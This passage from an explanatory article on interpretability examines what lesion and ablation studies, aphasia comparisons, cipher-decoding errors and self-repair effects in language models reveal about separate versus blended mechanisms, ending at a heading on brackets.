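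The size of the lesion also matters. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 heads because this was enough to make the model paraphrase without ending its ability to copy. They compare the result to deep dyslexia, but the comparison is loose because Llama-2-7b could still copy single English words in the list task. That task was also easy, since the prompt already contained nine correct answers. When they let the damaged models continue a list freely, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences around the listed words, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words.

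### The unclear result for Pythia

In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token heads also made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, though it could still copy English words and change them to capitals fairly well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may be "somewhat fused" because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

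Some of the paper's other results fit this idea. The heads with the highest token scores and those with the highest concept scores overlapped more in Pythia than in the Llama models. In OLMo-2-7b, some concept heads began as token heads early in training, as if one mechanism had gradually split into two. But OLMo-2-7b also had more overlap than the Llama models, yet it kept most of its ability to translate without token heads.

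A simpler possibility is that removing the same number of heads damages Pythia more. Its paraphrases were much poorer than the other models' with 32 heads ablated, and it copied more faithfully when the researchers ablated only 16 and gave it more of the sentence to start from. The released versions of OLMo from different points in its training allow a direct test of whether too little training explains Pythia's result. If it does, OLMo should show the same pattern after about 0.3 trillion tokens.

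The separation was also weaker in Llama-2-7b for words of only one token. For these words, copying the next token is nearly the same as copying the whole word, so token heads may help with translation. The apparent separation between the routes therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the test words.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues looked for separate parts on a larger scale, in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Patching every neuron individually would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching. It compares two versions of a problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16:

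importance ≈ (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the gap between the two answers' logits changes with the neuron's activity. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the original version and 0.5 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron contributes about (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6 to the gap.

For each task, the researchers selected the most important 0.1% of neurons. The sets for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. The researchers then ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on another task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they weren't.

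| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The 25.9% figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 (20 × 19) of the 580 pairs within a domain. If all four domains count equally, the average loss is about 19%. This is still much larger than 2.5%, but the separation is clearest for language and much less clear for social reasoning.

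The overlap figures also show that separation is a matter of degree. Two random sets of this size would overlap by at most 0.1%, so 3.0% is well above chance. But 12.9% is far too low for all the tasks in a domain to rely on one common set of neurons.

The damaged models' errors fit a division between language and physical reasoning. After the researchers ablated language neurons, the models made mistakes in grammar and word forms but mostly still reasoned correctly. After they ablated neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A general loss of ability would not easily produce both patterns. But this evidence comes from reading examples of the output, and counting each kind of error would be more convincing.

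### What GPT-2 rules out

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, while physical problems mention objects and materials. The groups of neurons might therefore reflect the words in the problems rather than the reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested whether vocabulary explained the groups by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words, so if vocabulary were the explanation, the analysis should have found the same four groups. Instead, it separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those three from one another.

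This is a useful control, but attribution patching identifies neurons that favour the right answer over a wrong one. It therefore finds little in a model that can't tell the two answers apart, however that model is organized. The researchers also controlled directly for similarity in meaning between prompts and found that the overlap between neurons still carried extra information. Similarity between answers could also affect the results, because many of the formal tasks end in a number, and neurons that help to write numbers could be mistaken for neurons for formal reasoning.

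### Formal and functional language skills

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, reports a weaker separation. It distinguishes formal skills, such as grammar and word forms, from functional skills, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, and compares five tasks of each kind in five models.

For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that was enough to perform it. To test a circuit, they replaced all activity outside it with activity from an altered input and checked that the model behaved the same way. This test shows which parts are sufficient for a task, whereas the ablations in the 46-task study show which are necessary.

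The circuits for formal and functional tasks had little in common, as one would expect if the skills were separate. But the circuits for different formal tasks also shared little with each other, so Hanna and colleagues found no single network for grammar. They then measured how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

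The two results are compatible because some connections matter more than others. Suppose two circuits for grammatical agreement have 100 connections each but share only 10. If those 10 carry the information about whether a noun is singular or plural, each circuit may be able to do much of what the other does.

The two studies' results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 12.9% within a domain, which is low too, but they call the organization modular because this is more than four times the overlap across domains. Hanna and colleagues looked for high overlap among formal tasks, like that reported for the brain's language areas. They also used different models, compared connections rather than individual neurons, and grouped several kinds of reasoning together.

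### Do separate domains mean separate rules and exceptions?

Separate domains tell us very little about how a model produces "holded", because regular and irregular verbs both belong to language.

Han and colleagues suggest that having separate neurons for different skills may keep training on one kind of problem from spoiling what the model has learned about another. A network could separate exceptions from rules for the same reason, since training on "pint" made Bullinaria's reading network worse at "tint". But many exceptions are partly regular, like "felt", and a network can learn these more easily if they share connections with regular verbs. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

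Two of the language tasks come closer to the question. They test whether a model chooses the right noun after words such as "this" and "these", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones such as "men". Even if the model used the same neurons for both tasks, this would not show that it forms regular and irregular plurals in the same way, because the tasks only require a choice between two existing forms. The model may represent both "men" and "books" as single tokens.

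The copying experiments are a better precedent because they separate two mechanisms within one task. Token heads apply the same operation to any token, much like a rule, while concept heads depend on words the model has learned. Both kinds of head support the same answer in ordinary copying, but a rule and a store of exceptions would support different answers for "hold", so researchers would have to test whether ablation can separate them in that case too.

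### Naming pictures after damage

Several recent studies compare damaged models with people who have aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. In a common clinical test, people name pictures. A person with aphasia who is shown a cat might say "dog", which is related in meaning, or "mat", which is related in sound.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used such a test to compare LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes in both images and text, with 88 patients. They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by replacing each affected weight w with w × (1 + ε), where ε is random noise. By varying the layer, the amount of noise and the number of affected units, they collected about 37 million answers.

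A model could make the same proportion of each error as the patients but make them on entirely different pictures. The researchers therefore asked whether each kind of response occurred on the same pictures. The table gives the rank correlation across 175 pictures, with invented examples:

| Response to a cat | Type | Correlation with patients |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Correct | 0.50 |
| "chair" | Unrelated | 0.44 |
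| Silence | No response | 0.42 |
| "rat" | Mixed (meaning and sound) | 0.41 |
| "cag" | Nonword that sounds similar | 0.35 |
| "dog" | Semantic | 0.32 |
| "mat" | Formal (sound only) | 0.11 |
| "flurp" | Neologism (unrelated nonword) | 0.08 |

The first six correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not. The paper describes this as a match in six of eight error categories, but one of those six is the correct answer, so the match covers five of seven kinds of error.

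### Inference from a missing component

Most studies in this field infer a system's parts from its errors. Yang and colleagues instead start from a part that LLaVA lacks and draw a conclusion about people. According to a standard theory of speech, people first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA chooses among words but has no component for assembling sounds. If the two stages are separate in people, damaging LLaVA should reproduce the errors people make when the first stage is damaged, but not those they make when the second is. Yang and colleagues found no match for formal errors and neologisms, and they take this as evidence for the two stages.

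They answer some simple objections well. Rarity doesn't seem to explain the missing match, since they give a base rate of 6.3% for formal errors and only 2.7% for semantic ones. The model's results were also almost identical when they repeated the experiment with different random noise, so unreliable measurement can't explain it either.

A more serious problem is that nonwords that sound like the target did match, although the theory assigns them to the sound stage. The researchers had classed these errors as ambiguous in advance, so either result would have fitted their prediction. They attribute the match to the words' general difficulty, which can cause such errors in people and in LLaVA for different reasons. But if general difficulty can produce a match without a shared mechanism, it could also explain some of the other matches. Rare words, for example, are probably harder for almost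 any damaged system.

The difference between matching and non-matching errors is also not clear-cut, even though the correlation is significant only for the matching ones. The 95% confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and −0.04 to 0.26 for formal ones. If the two correlations are treated as independent, they differ by roughly two standard errors, which is borderline. When the researchers damaged only layer 19, the correlation for formal errors rose to 0.27, although the highest correlation among 40 layers will be high partly by chance.

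The prediction about formal errors wasn't entirely new either. An earlier paper by the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), had found that these errors were much rarer in the model than in patients who make mostly formal errors. It had not tested whether the errors occurred on the same pictures, so that part of the prediction could still have failed.

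Yang and colleagues also compared the most common error on each picture, leaving out missing responses, and LLaVA's never matched the patients'. They attribute this, too, to the missing sound component. The model seems to have difficulty with some of the same pictures as the patients, but it usually makes different errors on them.

Finally, a controlled lesion experiment compares a system with and without one part, whereas LLaVA differs from people in many ways besides its missing sound component. The researchers suggest a better test, which is to add a sound component and see whether the formal errors begin to match. Even then, we would mainly learn about human speech, not whether the parts LLaVA already has are separate from each other.

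### Searching for a chosen kind of aphasia

Researchers can also start with a type of aphasia and search for damage to a model that imitates it. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal would make a model's text resemble the speech of people with one of these types, or with aphasia in general.

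The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They also gave it examples of gibberish from damaged models, so that it wouldn't mistake ordinary machine failure for aphasia. The search then had three steps:

1. Ablate each head individually, and rank the heads by how much the resulting text resembles the target type.
2. Ablate more and more heads in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
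3. Restore every head that isn't needed to keep the probability above 0.5.

In the main comparison, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of seven models, two storytelling or instruction tasks and three targets. Six methods that relied on patients' transcripts and didn't use the classifier as their main guide each succeeded in 2 to 10. The comparison favours the new method, since the classifier guided the search and was also used to score the results. But human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the search's success wasn't just due to faults in the classifier.

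This is weak evidence that the models have a part whose loss causes Broca's aphasia, because the search keeps whatever damage gives the desired result. A model with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads and 166 million groups of three, so even a thoroughly blended model could well have some combination whose removal leads to broken grammar on one prompt. The third step also guarantees that every remaining head is necessary, so their necessity isn't evidence that they form a natural unit.

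Further tests in the paper are evidence against separate modules. For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. In total, they shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made the text more like one type of aphasia, it usually also made the text more like the other.

The type of aphasia also did not carry over to new prompts. If a lesion had removed a component for grammar, the model should have produced broken grammar when describing how to make a sandwich as well as when telling the story of Cinderella. The lesions damaged the models' language on new prompts, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. Restoring single heads while the model read the prompt usually ended the imitation of aphasia, but 80% of the resulting answers were gibberish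 and only 13% were normal.

Another method worked better on new prompts. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added this difference to an intact model's activity. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The types may therefore be distinguished by a direction in the model's activity rather than a set of heads. But the directions for the two types were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical.

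### Do damaged models resemble patients?

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) claims in its title that damaging parts of a language model produces patterns of error like those seen in people with aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested such claims without choosing lesions for their effects. They damaged seven kinds of weight matrix across the layers of five models with about 1 billion parameters each, setting between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero. This design shows how often each kind of failure occurs among such lesions.

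They scored the models' texts with a clinical test adapted for written language, which *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) introduced. For comparison, they scored 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank transcripts | Models' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
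| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic content | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller sample scored by experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, especially when they selected lesions for this resemblance, but concluded that the differences were much larger than the similarities.

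The repetition loops are the least convincing difference. In their main analyses, Roll and colleagues took the model's most probable next token and did nothing to discourage repetition. The researchers who searched for chosen aphasias had to add a repetition penalty because some of their models looped even when undamaged. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exaggerate loops and that the results for combinations of symptoms depend on how the model selects its words. They also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score most of the texts. The near absence of word-finding trouble is harder to explain by repetition alone, although other symptoms have less chance to appear in a text stuck in a loop.

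This study and the picture-naming study are compatible, because a damaged model can have trouble naming some of the same pictures as patients and still produce a very different mixture of symptoms in longer texts. Both results are possible even if the model isn't divided up like a brain.

Roll and colleagues found that damage to the multilayer perceptrons caused more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word sounds (as far as these can be judged from spelling). The pattern appeared in all three families of models, but the effect was small. When the lesions matched in layer and severity, the two symptom profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points, counting all symptoms together. Both parts affected most of the same symptoms, so the result fits overlapping contributions better than separate modules for meaning and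 fluency.

Model size also affected the results. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a component in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers compensated. The difference between attention and the multilayer perceptrons reappeared only when several layers were damaged at once.

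## Why the inference fails in transformers

Psychologists developed the inference from errors to parts with human patients in mind, and some of its assumptions don't suit large transformers. For example, a language model learns to predict text, so it tends to favour probable answers whatever the task.

### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13 uses a shift of 13, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Only one answer fits the cipher text, so the answer's probability shouldn't matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. One fluent mistake came with a shift of 12, which is much rarer online, when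 GPT-4 decoded the cipher text for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates, and the second factor helps choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoded letters favour "staz" over "stay" by 50 to 1, but "stay" is 10,000 times as common in ordinary text. The product then favours "stay" by 200 to 1. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately, and a single set of parameters could produce the same behaviour.

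A model's preference for probable text could easily be mistaken for a memory route. A system that decodes familiar words well and nonsense badly resembles WB, the patient who read 90% of real words and no invented ones. The preference would also make a model better at "held" than at "strove", because "held" is more common. The theory of a separate store predicts the same difference.

One control is to ask for the same words in a task where stored pairs can't help. GPT-4 reversed word sequences correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. It is unlikely to have memorized the reversed sentences, so better performance on common answers isn't enough to show that a model has stored those answers. For verbs, a researcher could ask the model to spell "dleh" backwards, which gives "held". If word frequency matters as much there as it does for past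 tenses, the frequency effect isn't evidence that the model stores past tenses.

### Memory and noise in written reasoning

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) separated answer probability from two other influences. It used chain-of-thought prompting to have GPT-4 write out the decoding of each letter before giving the whole word. The answers were seven-letter strings, from common words like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw", and the tests covered all 25 possible shifts.

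GPT-4 did better on common words, as before. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute its unusually high accuracy on rot-13, the most common shift online, to memorization. Otherwise, accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25. They call this noisy reasoning. If each step through the alphabet can go wrong, errors should be proportional to the number of steps in the shorter direction, which is min(n, 26 − n) for a shift of n. Some of the errors were systematic. Decoding a letter in rot-20 requires moving back 20 places or forward 6, but GPT-4 sometimes moved back 6.

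These errors don't mean that GPT-4 lacked a general procedure, because it solved an equivalent task with numbers almost perfectly. The results for two of the shifts, with 100 words in each row, show where many of the errors arose:

| Cipher and answer | All letters right in the written steps | Right answer after right steps | Right answer after wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-4, common word | 26 | 19 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
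| rot-4, nonsense | 21 | 7 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| rot-13, common word | 16 | 15 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| rot-13, nonsense | 16 | 7 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

GPT-4 decoded the letters about as well for nonsense as for common words. On rot-4, its accuracy was 53% for common words and 8% for nonsense, and most of that difference came from the last step, when it put the letters together. Its higher accuracy on rot-13 than on rot-4 also appeared only in that step.

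Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have two paths to the answer in rot-13, one through the written letters and one directly from the cipher text. The common words are poor evidence for this, since a preference for real words could turn "marimer" into "mariner" without using the cipher text again. The nonsense words are much better evidence, because training on ordinary text would do little to make GPT-4 prefer a string like "xcbrouw". GPT-4 still recovered from wrong letters in 19 of 84 cases with rot-13, compared with 1 of 79 with rot-4. A preference for familiar fragments might correct a few of these words, but it should have helped with rot-4 too.

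The second path could be direct decoding rather than a store of words. GPT-4 may be better at decoding rot-13 without writing down the letters because its training text contained so much of it. A researcher could test this by asking GPT-4 to decode the same nonsense words without writing any steps.

### Do reasoning models still do this?

Later models trained specifically to reason show weaker effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this kind. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But on most tasks, it did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, unless the researchers made the problems harder.

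Results from 2025 and 2026 are less direct. Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, is less common in training text than shift ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini outperformed GPT-4o particularly clearly on Atbash, and presented this as a sign of better generalization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, did even better, so training for reasoning can't be the only way to achieve this.

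*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that spell out a strategy for the task. These prompts helped most with rare shifts and also improved some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. In one breakdown of rot-13 errors in *CipherBank* (2025), 38% were wrongly decoded names and only 1.4% were failures of reasoning. A preference for probable text would produce this pattern because names are hard to guess from context, but the pattern might also reflect how many names the messages contained. None of these models is recent, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

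### When other parts compensate

When a suspected memory route is removed, the rest of a transformer can compensate and hide the effect. Removing the route is therefore not necessarily a better test than studying errors.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways while a 7-billion-parameter model completed factual statements. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

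Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several model families. The compensation was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's logit is 2.57 above the other name's, and that removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. The odds of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Someone who counted only wrong answers would probably conclude that the three heads were unnecessary.

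Compensation can also create a false dissociation. Suppose one component serves both regular and irregular verbs, but only the regular verbs have a backup. Ablating the component then causes errors on "held" but not on "walked", so the component looks like a separate store of exceptions.

Gong and colleagues address this by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. A backup should matter much more the second time. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. It scored 0.941, while the best method based only on the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40, so the method wasn't just detecting a weakened model. It requires the researcher to know the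 main heads already.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything takes over after an ablation. They suggest that the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated part in the intact model. To test this, they changed the strength of a signal in small steps while four models judged statements true or false. The signal's strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. In their account, a later part's contribution to the right answer lies on a straight line:

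contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the part's contribution when λ is 0. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if b = 1 and γ = −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when λ is 0. After an ablation, it looks like a backup that has switched on, although its formula hasn't changed.

Of the 81 later parts they tested in this way, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for other parts of these models, because the researchers chose parts that raise or lower the logits of words for truth and falsity. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small also followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

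A part that starts to support "held" after an ablation may be a second memory route, or it may only have been suppressing the first route. Ablating at several strengths can distinguish these possibilities where a single ablation can't, because a backup that switches on only after a failure shouldn't respond linearly to ablation strength.

Compensation may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads in six Pythia models doing the same kind of name task. When the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's advantage, Pythia-410M's margin ended about 0.05 logits above its original value, while Pythia-12B's fell by about 0.38. If this holds for other tasks, larger models' errors should be a better guide to what the ablation removed. Compensation would also be a less convincing explanation for why the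 7-billion-parameter model showed no aphasia-like symptoms after damage to a single layer. Each component may instead have contributed too little for its loss to show.

### Several explanations that all fit

More than one explanation can survive even when a researcher is free to intervene on every part of a network. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are at least two ways to describe how it works:

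- **Rule and exception:** The output is 1 if any input is 1, except when both are.
- **Two detectors:** One part detects "1, 0", another detects "0, 1", and the output is 1 if either part responds.

Both descriptions give the right output for all four possible inputs. If one network were built the first way and another the second, ablation could distinguish them. Removing the exception would produce a 1 for "1, 1", an overregularization, while removing a detector would produce a 0 for an input that should give 1.

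A trained network may fit several descriptions at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network in causal tests, which check whether changing the network's activity has the effects the algorithm predicts.

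These networks have very few possible inputs, so there is little evidence to rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can receive far more inputs, but it also contains far more candidate circuits, and it is hard to say which difference matters more. Researchers could still tell separate from blended mechanisms without identifying a unique circuit, if every circuit that passed the tests had a component needed only for exceptions, or if none did.

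### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw the same pictures, including a skull, an apple and a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to train the others to reproduce the finished pictures.

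The networks were organized very differently inside. The Picbreeder networks had what Kumar and colleagues call unified factored representations. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that such a network represents a regularity in one place and keeps independent features separate. The other networks' representations were closer to "fractured" and "entangled", splitting up regularities and mixing independent features together. This difference resembles the one between a modular mechanism and a blended one.

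Since the networks draw the same picture, their outputs can't distinguish them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how, in general, two representations can agree on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. Kumar and colleagues intervened by gradually changing the networks' weights, which made the difference in organization clear.

Further training is another kind of intervention. According to the 2026 paper, networks with factored representations are better at keeping old skills while they learn new ones. A network's errors after further training may therefore reveal more about its organization than its earlier outputs did. But drawing a single picture is very different from modelling language, and these comparisons don't show how common either kind of organization is in language models.

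### Neurons or directions

Whether a network looks modular can also depend on which units the experimenter ablates. In Saha and colleagues' small networks, ablating groups of neurons did not separate two tasks, but ablating directions in the networks' activity did. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose r is a signal for a rule, e is a signal for an exception, and two neurons carry both:

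n₁ = r + e

n₂ = r − e

Ablating either neuron disturbs both signals, r and e. Half the sum of the two activities is r and half the difference is e, so an experimenter can remove e and leave r unchanged by replacing both activities with their average. The exception does have a separate part, which is a direction rather than a neuron.

Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each task has its own neurons. At the next, a rotation of the axes separates the tasks, as in the example. The loosest level allows other reversible linear transformations, so the directions don't have to be at right angles. A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the looser ones.

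They measure the separation with a double-dissociation index:

index = max[min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0]

S₁ and S₂ are the losses of accuracy on the two tasks that the ablations are meant to impair, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks they are meant to spare. With invented numbers for regular and irregular verbs:

| Ablation | Loss on regular verbs | Loss on irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
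| Neurons for regular verbs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Neurons for irregular verbs | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Direction for regular verbs | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Direction for irregular verbs | 0.10 | 0.60 |

For the neurons, the smaller intended loss is 0.50 and the larger unintended loss is 0.55. Their difference is negative, so the index is 0. For the directions, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

A low score can also mean that the search failed to find the best separation. In another type of network, Saha and colleagues got 0.59 with groups of neurons, 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with the looser transformations. The looser transformations include every rotation, so their best possible score is at least 0.73, and the search that got 0.70 missed a better separation.

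Conversely, a flexible search could find separate directions in almost any network. Saha and colleagues tested the ablations on new data and reported controls suggesting that the structure was already in the network. For verbs, a useful control would be to run the same search on an arbitrary division, such as regular verbs beginning with b and those beginning with p. If these separated as cleanly as regular and irregular verbs, the index would not be evidence for a rule and a store of exceptions.

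### Too few errors, from too many sources

A more basic problem is that strong models make few errors on simple tasks. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview to form acronyms, it scored 100% using each word's first letter and 99.9% using each word's second letter, a much rarer task. At an error rate of 0.1%, a researcher needs about 20,000 prompts to collect 20 errors.

One remedy for a lack of errors is to make the task harder. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order seemed as easy for o1-preview as sorting them normally, until the researchers used only words beginning with i. The model then did substantially worse on reverse order. But a harder task may also require a different mechanism. Another remedy is to count the tokens a model uses while reasoning. To form acronyms from second letters, o1-preview used far more tokens than it did for first letters, although its accuracy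 was nearly the same. This shows that the rarer second-letter task was harder, but it provides no errors whose form could identify a mechanism.

Written reasoning also makes the remaining errors harder to interpret. Of GPT-4's 92 wrong answers for nonsense words in rot-4, 78 followed a mistake in the letters it wrote out and 14 followed correct letters. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly decoded every letter to get "rakibo zlmqwe" but then answered "ranker zlmqwe", changing only the string that resembles a real word. Someone who saw only the final answer might have attributed the error to the decoding.

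OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, so users couldn't sort its errors this way. Tool use also makes errors harder to interpret. If a model writes a program to add two numbers, a wrong answer may come from the program or from copying the result, and neither error shows how the model itself adds. Tokenization adds other patterns to the errors, such as the cycle of three in GPT-5's addition errors.

### Can near misses replace errors?

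Even when a model answers correctly, it gives some probability to wrong answers. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) used such probabilities to measure uncertainty in DeepSeek-v3.2. Its questions had ten options, labelled A to J, so the model's scores for single tokens were enough to calculate the probability of every option.

The same method could make up for a shortage of errors. When a model samples its answer from these probabilities, the probability of a wrong token is how often that error occurs. A wrong answer whose logit is 7 below the right one's, with no other serious competitors, appears about once in 1,100 attempts, so reading the logits once is much easier than waiting for the error.

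Near misses are harder to identify from token probabilities when an answer has several tokens. A model that builds "holded" from pieces might give "hold" a high probability because it is close to writing "holded" or because it is close to leaving the verb unchanged. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also has to include the probability of "ed" after it. When a model writes out its reasoning, the important near miss may occur many tokens before the answer. Once the model has written a wrong letter, it may give the wrong word a probability close to 1.

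A near miss may also have a different cause from an error. In one kind of selection, the system uses the rule only when memory is too weak. "Holded" could then have a very low logit until memory fails, and suddenly become the most likely answer. Under summation, the rule contributes to the logit of "holded" even when "held" has the highest logit. Near misses are therefore a better substitute for errors under summation than under this kind of selection.

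Damage that causes no wrong answers doesn't always show up in the logits either. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the logit margin fell in Pythia-12B, though perhaps not enough to change any answers. It didn't fall in Pythia-410M, because the rest of the network had compensated.

GPT-J would be a good model for testing whether near misses can substitute for errors, because it still gets many sums wrong, usually by exactly 10. If its second choice is also usually off by 10 when it gets a sum right, near misses are probably a reasonable substitute on that task, but not if its second choice is usually just a common number.

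## Using errors to plan and test interpretability work

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out which sums a forgotten carry would affect and found that GPT-J's errors of exactly ten did not fit that pattern. This check needed only the model's answers. Such predictions can save researchers a lot of patching and can later test what the patching finds.

A researcher could proceed in five steps:

1. Write each rival mechanism as a short program that gives a specific answer, right or wrong, for every input.
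2. Run the programs on inputs that played no part in writing them, and count how often each one gives the model's wrong answers.
3. Build inputs on which the remaining programs disagree, and test the model on those.
4. Choose where to patch or ablate by asking which components the best program needs.
5. Before intervening, write down which wrong answers should appear and which right answers should survive.

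The second step concentrates on errors because any program that solves the task will agree with a good model almost all the time. Networks also make occasional slips, so each program needs an allowance for them. If that allowance is 5%, an answer that matches one program's prediction but not its rival's favours the first program by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. A model tends to fail on similar inputs together, though, so it is safer to use many varied ones. All the programs may also be wrong. If the best one matches only 60% of a model's yes-or-no answers, it describes the model poorly even if its rivals do worse.

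### An example with brackets

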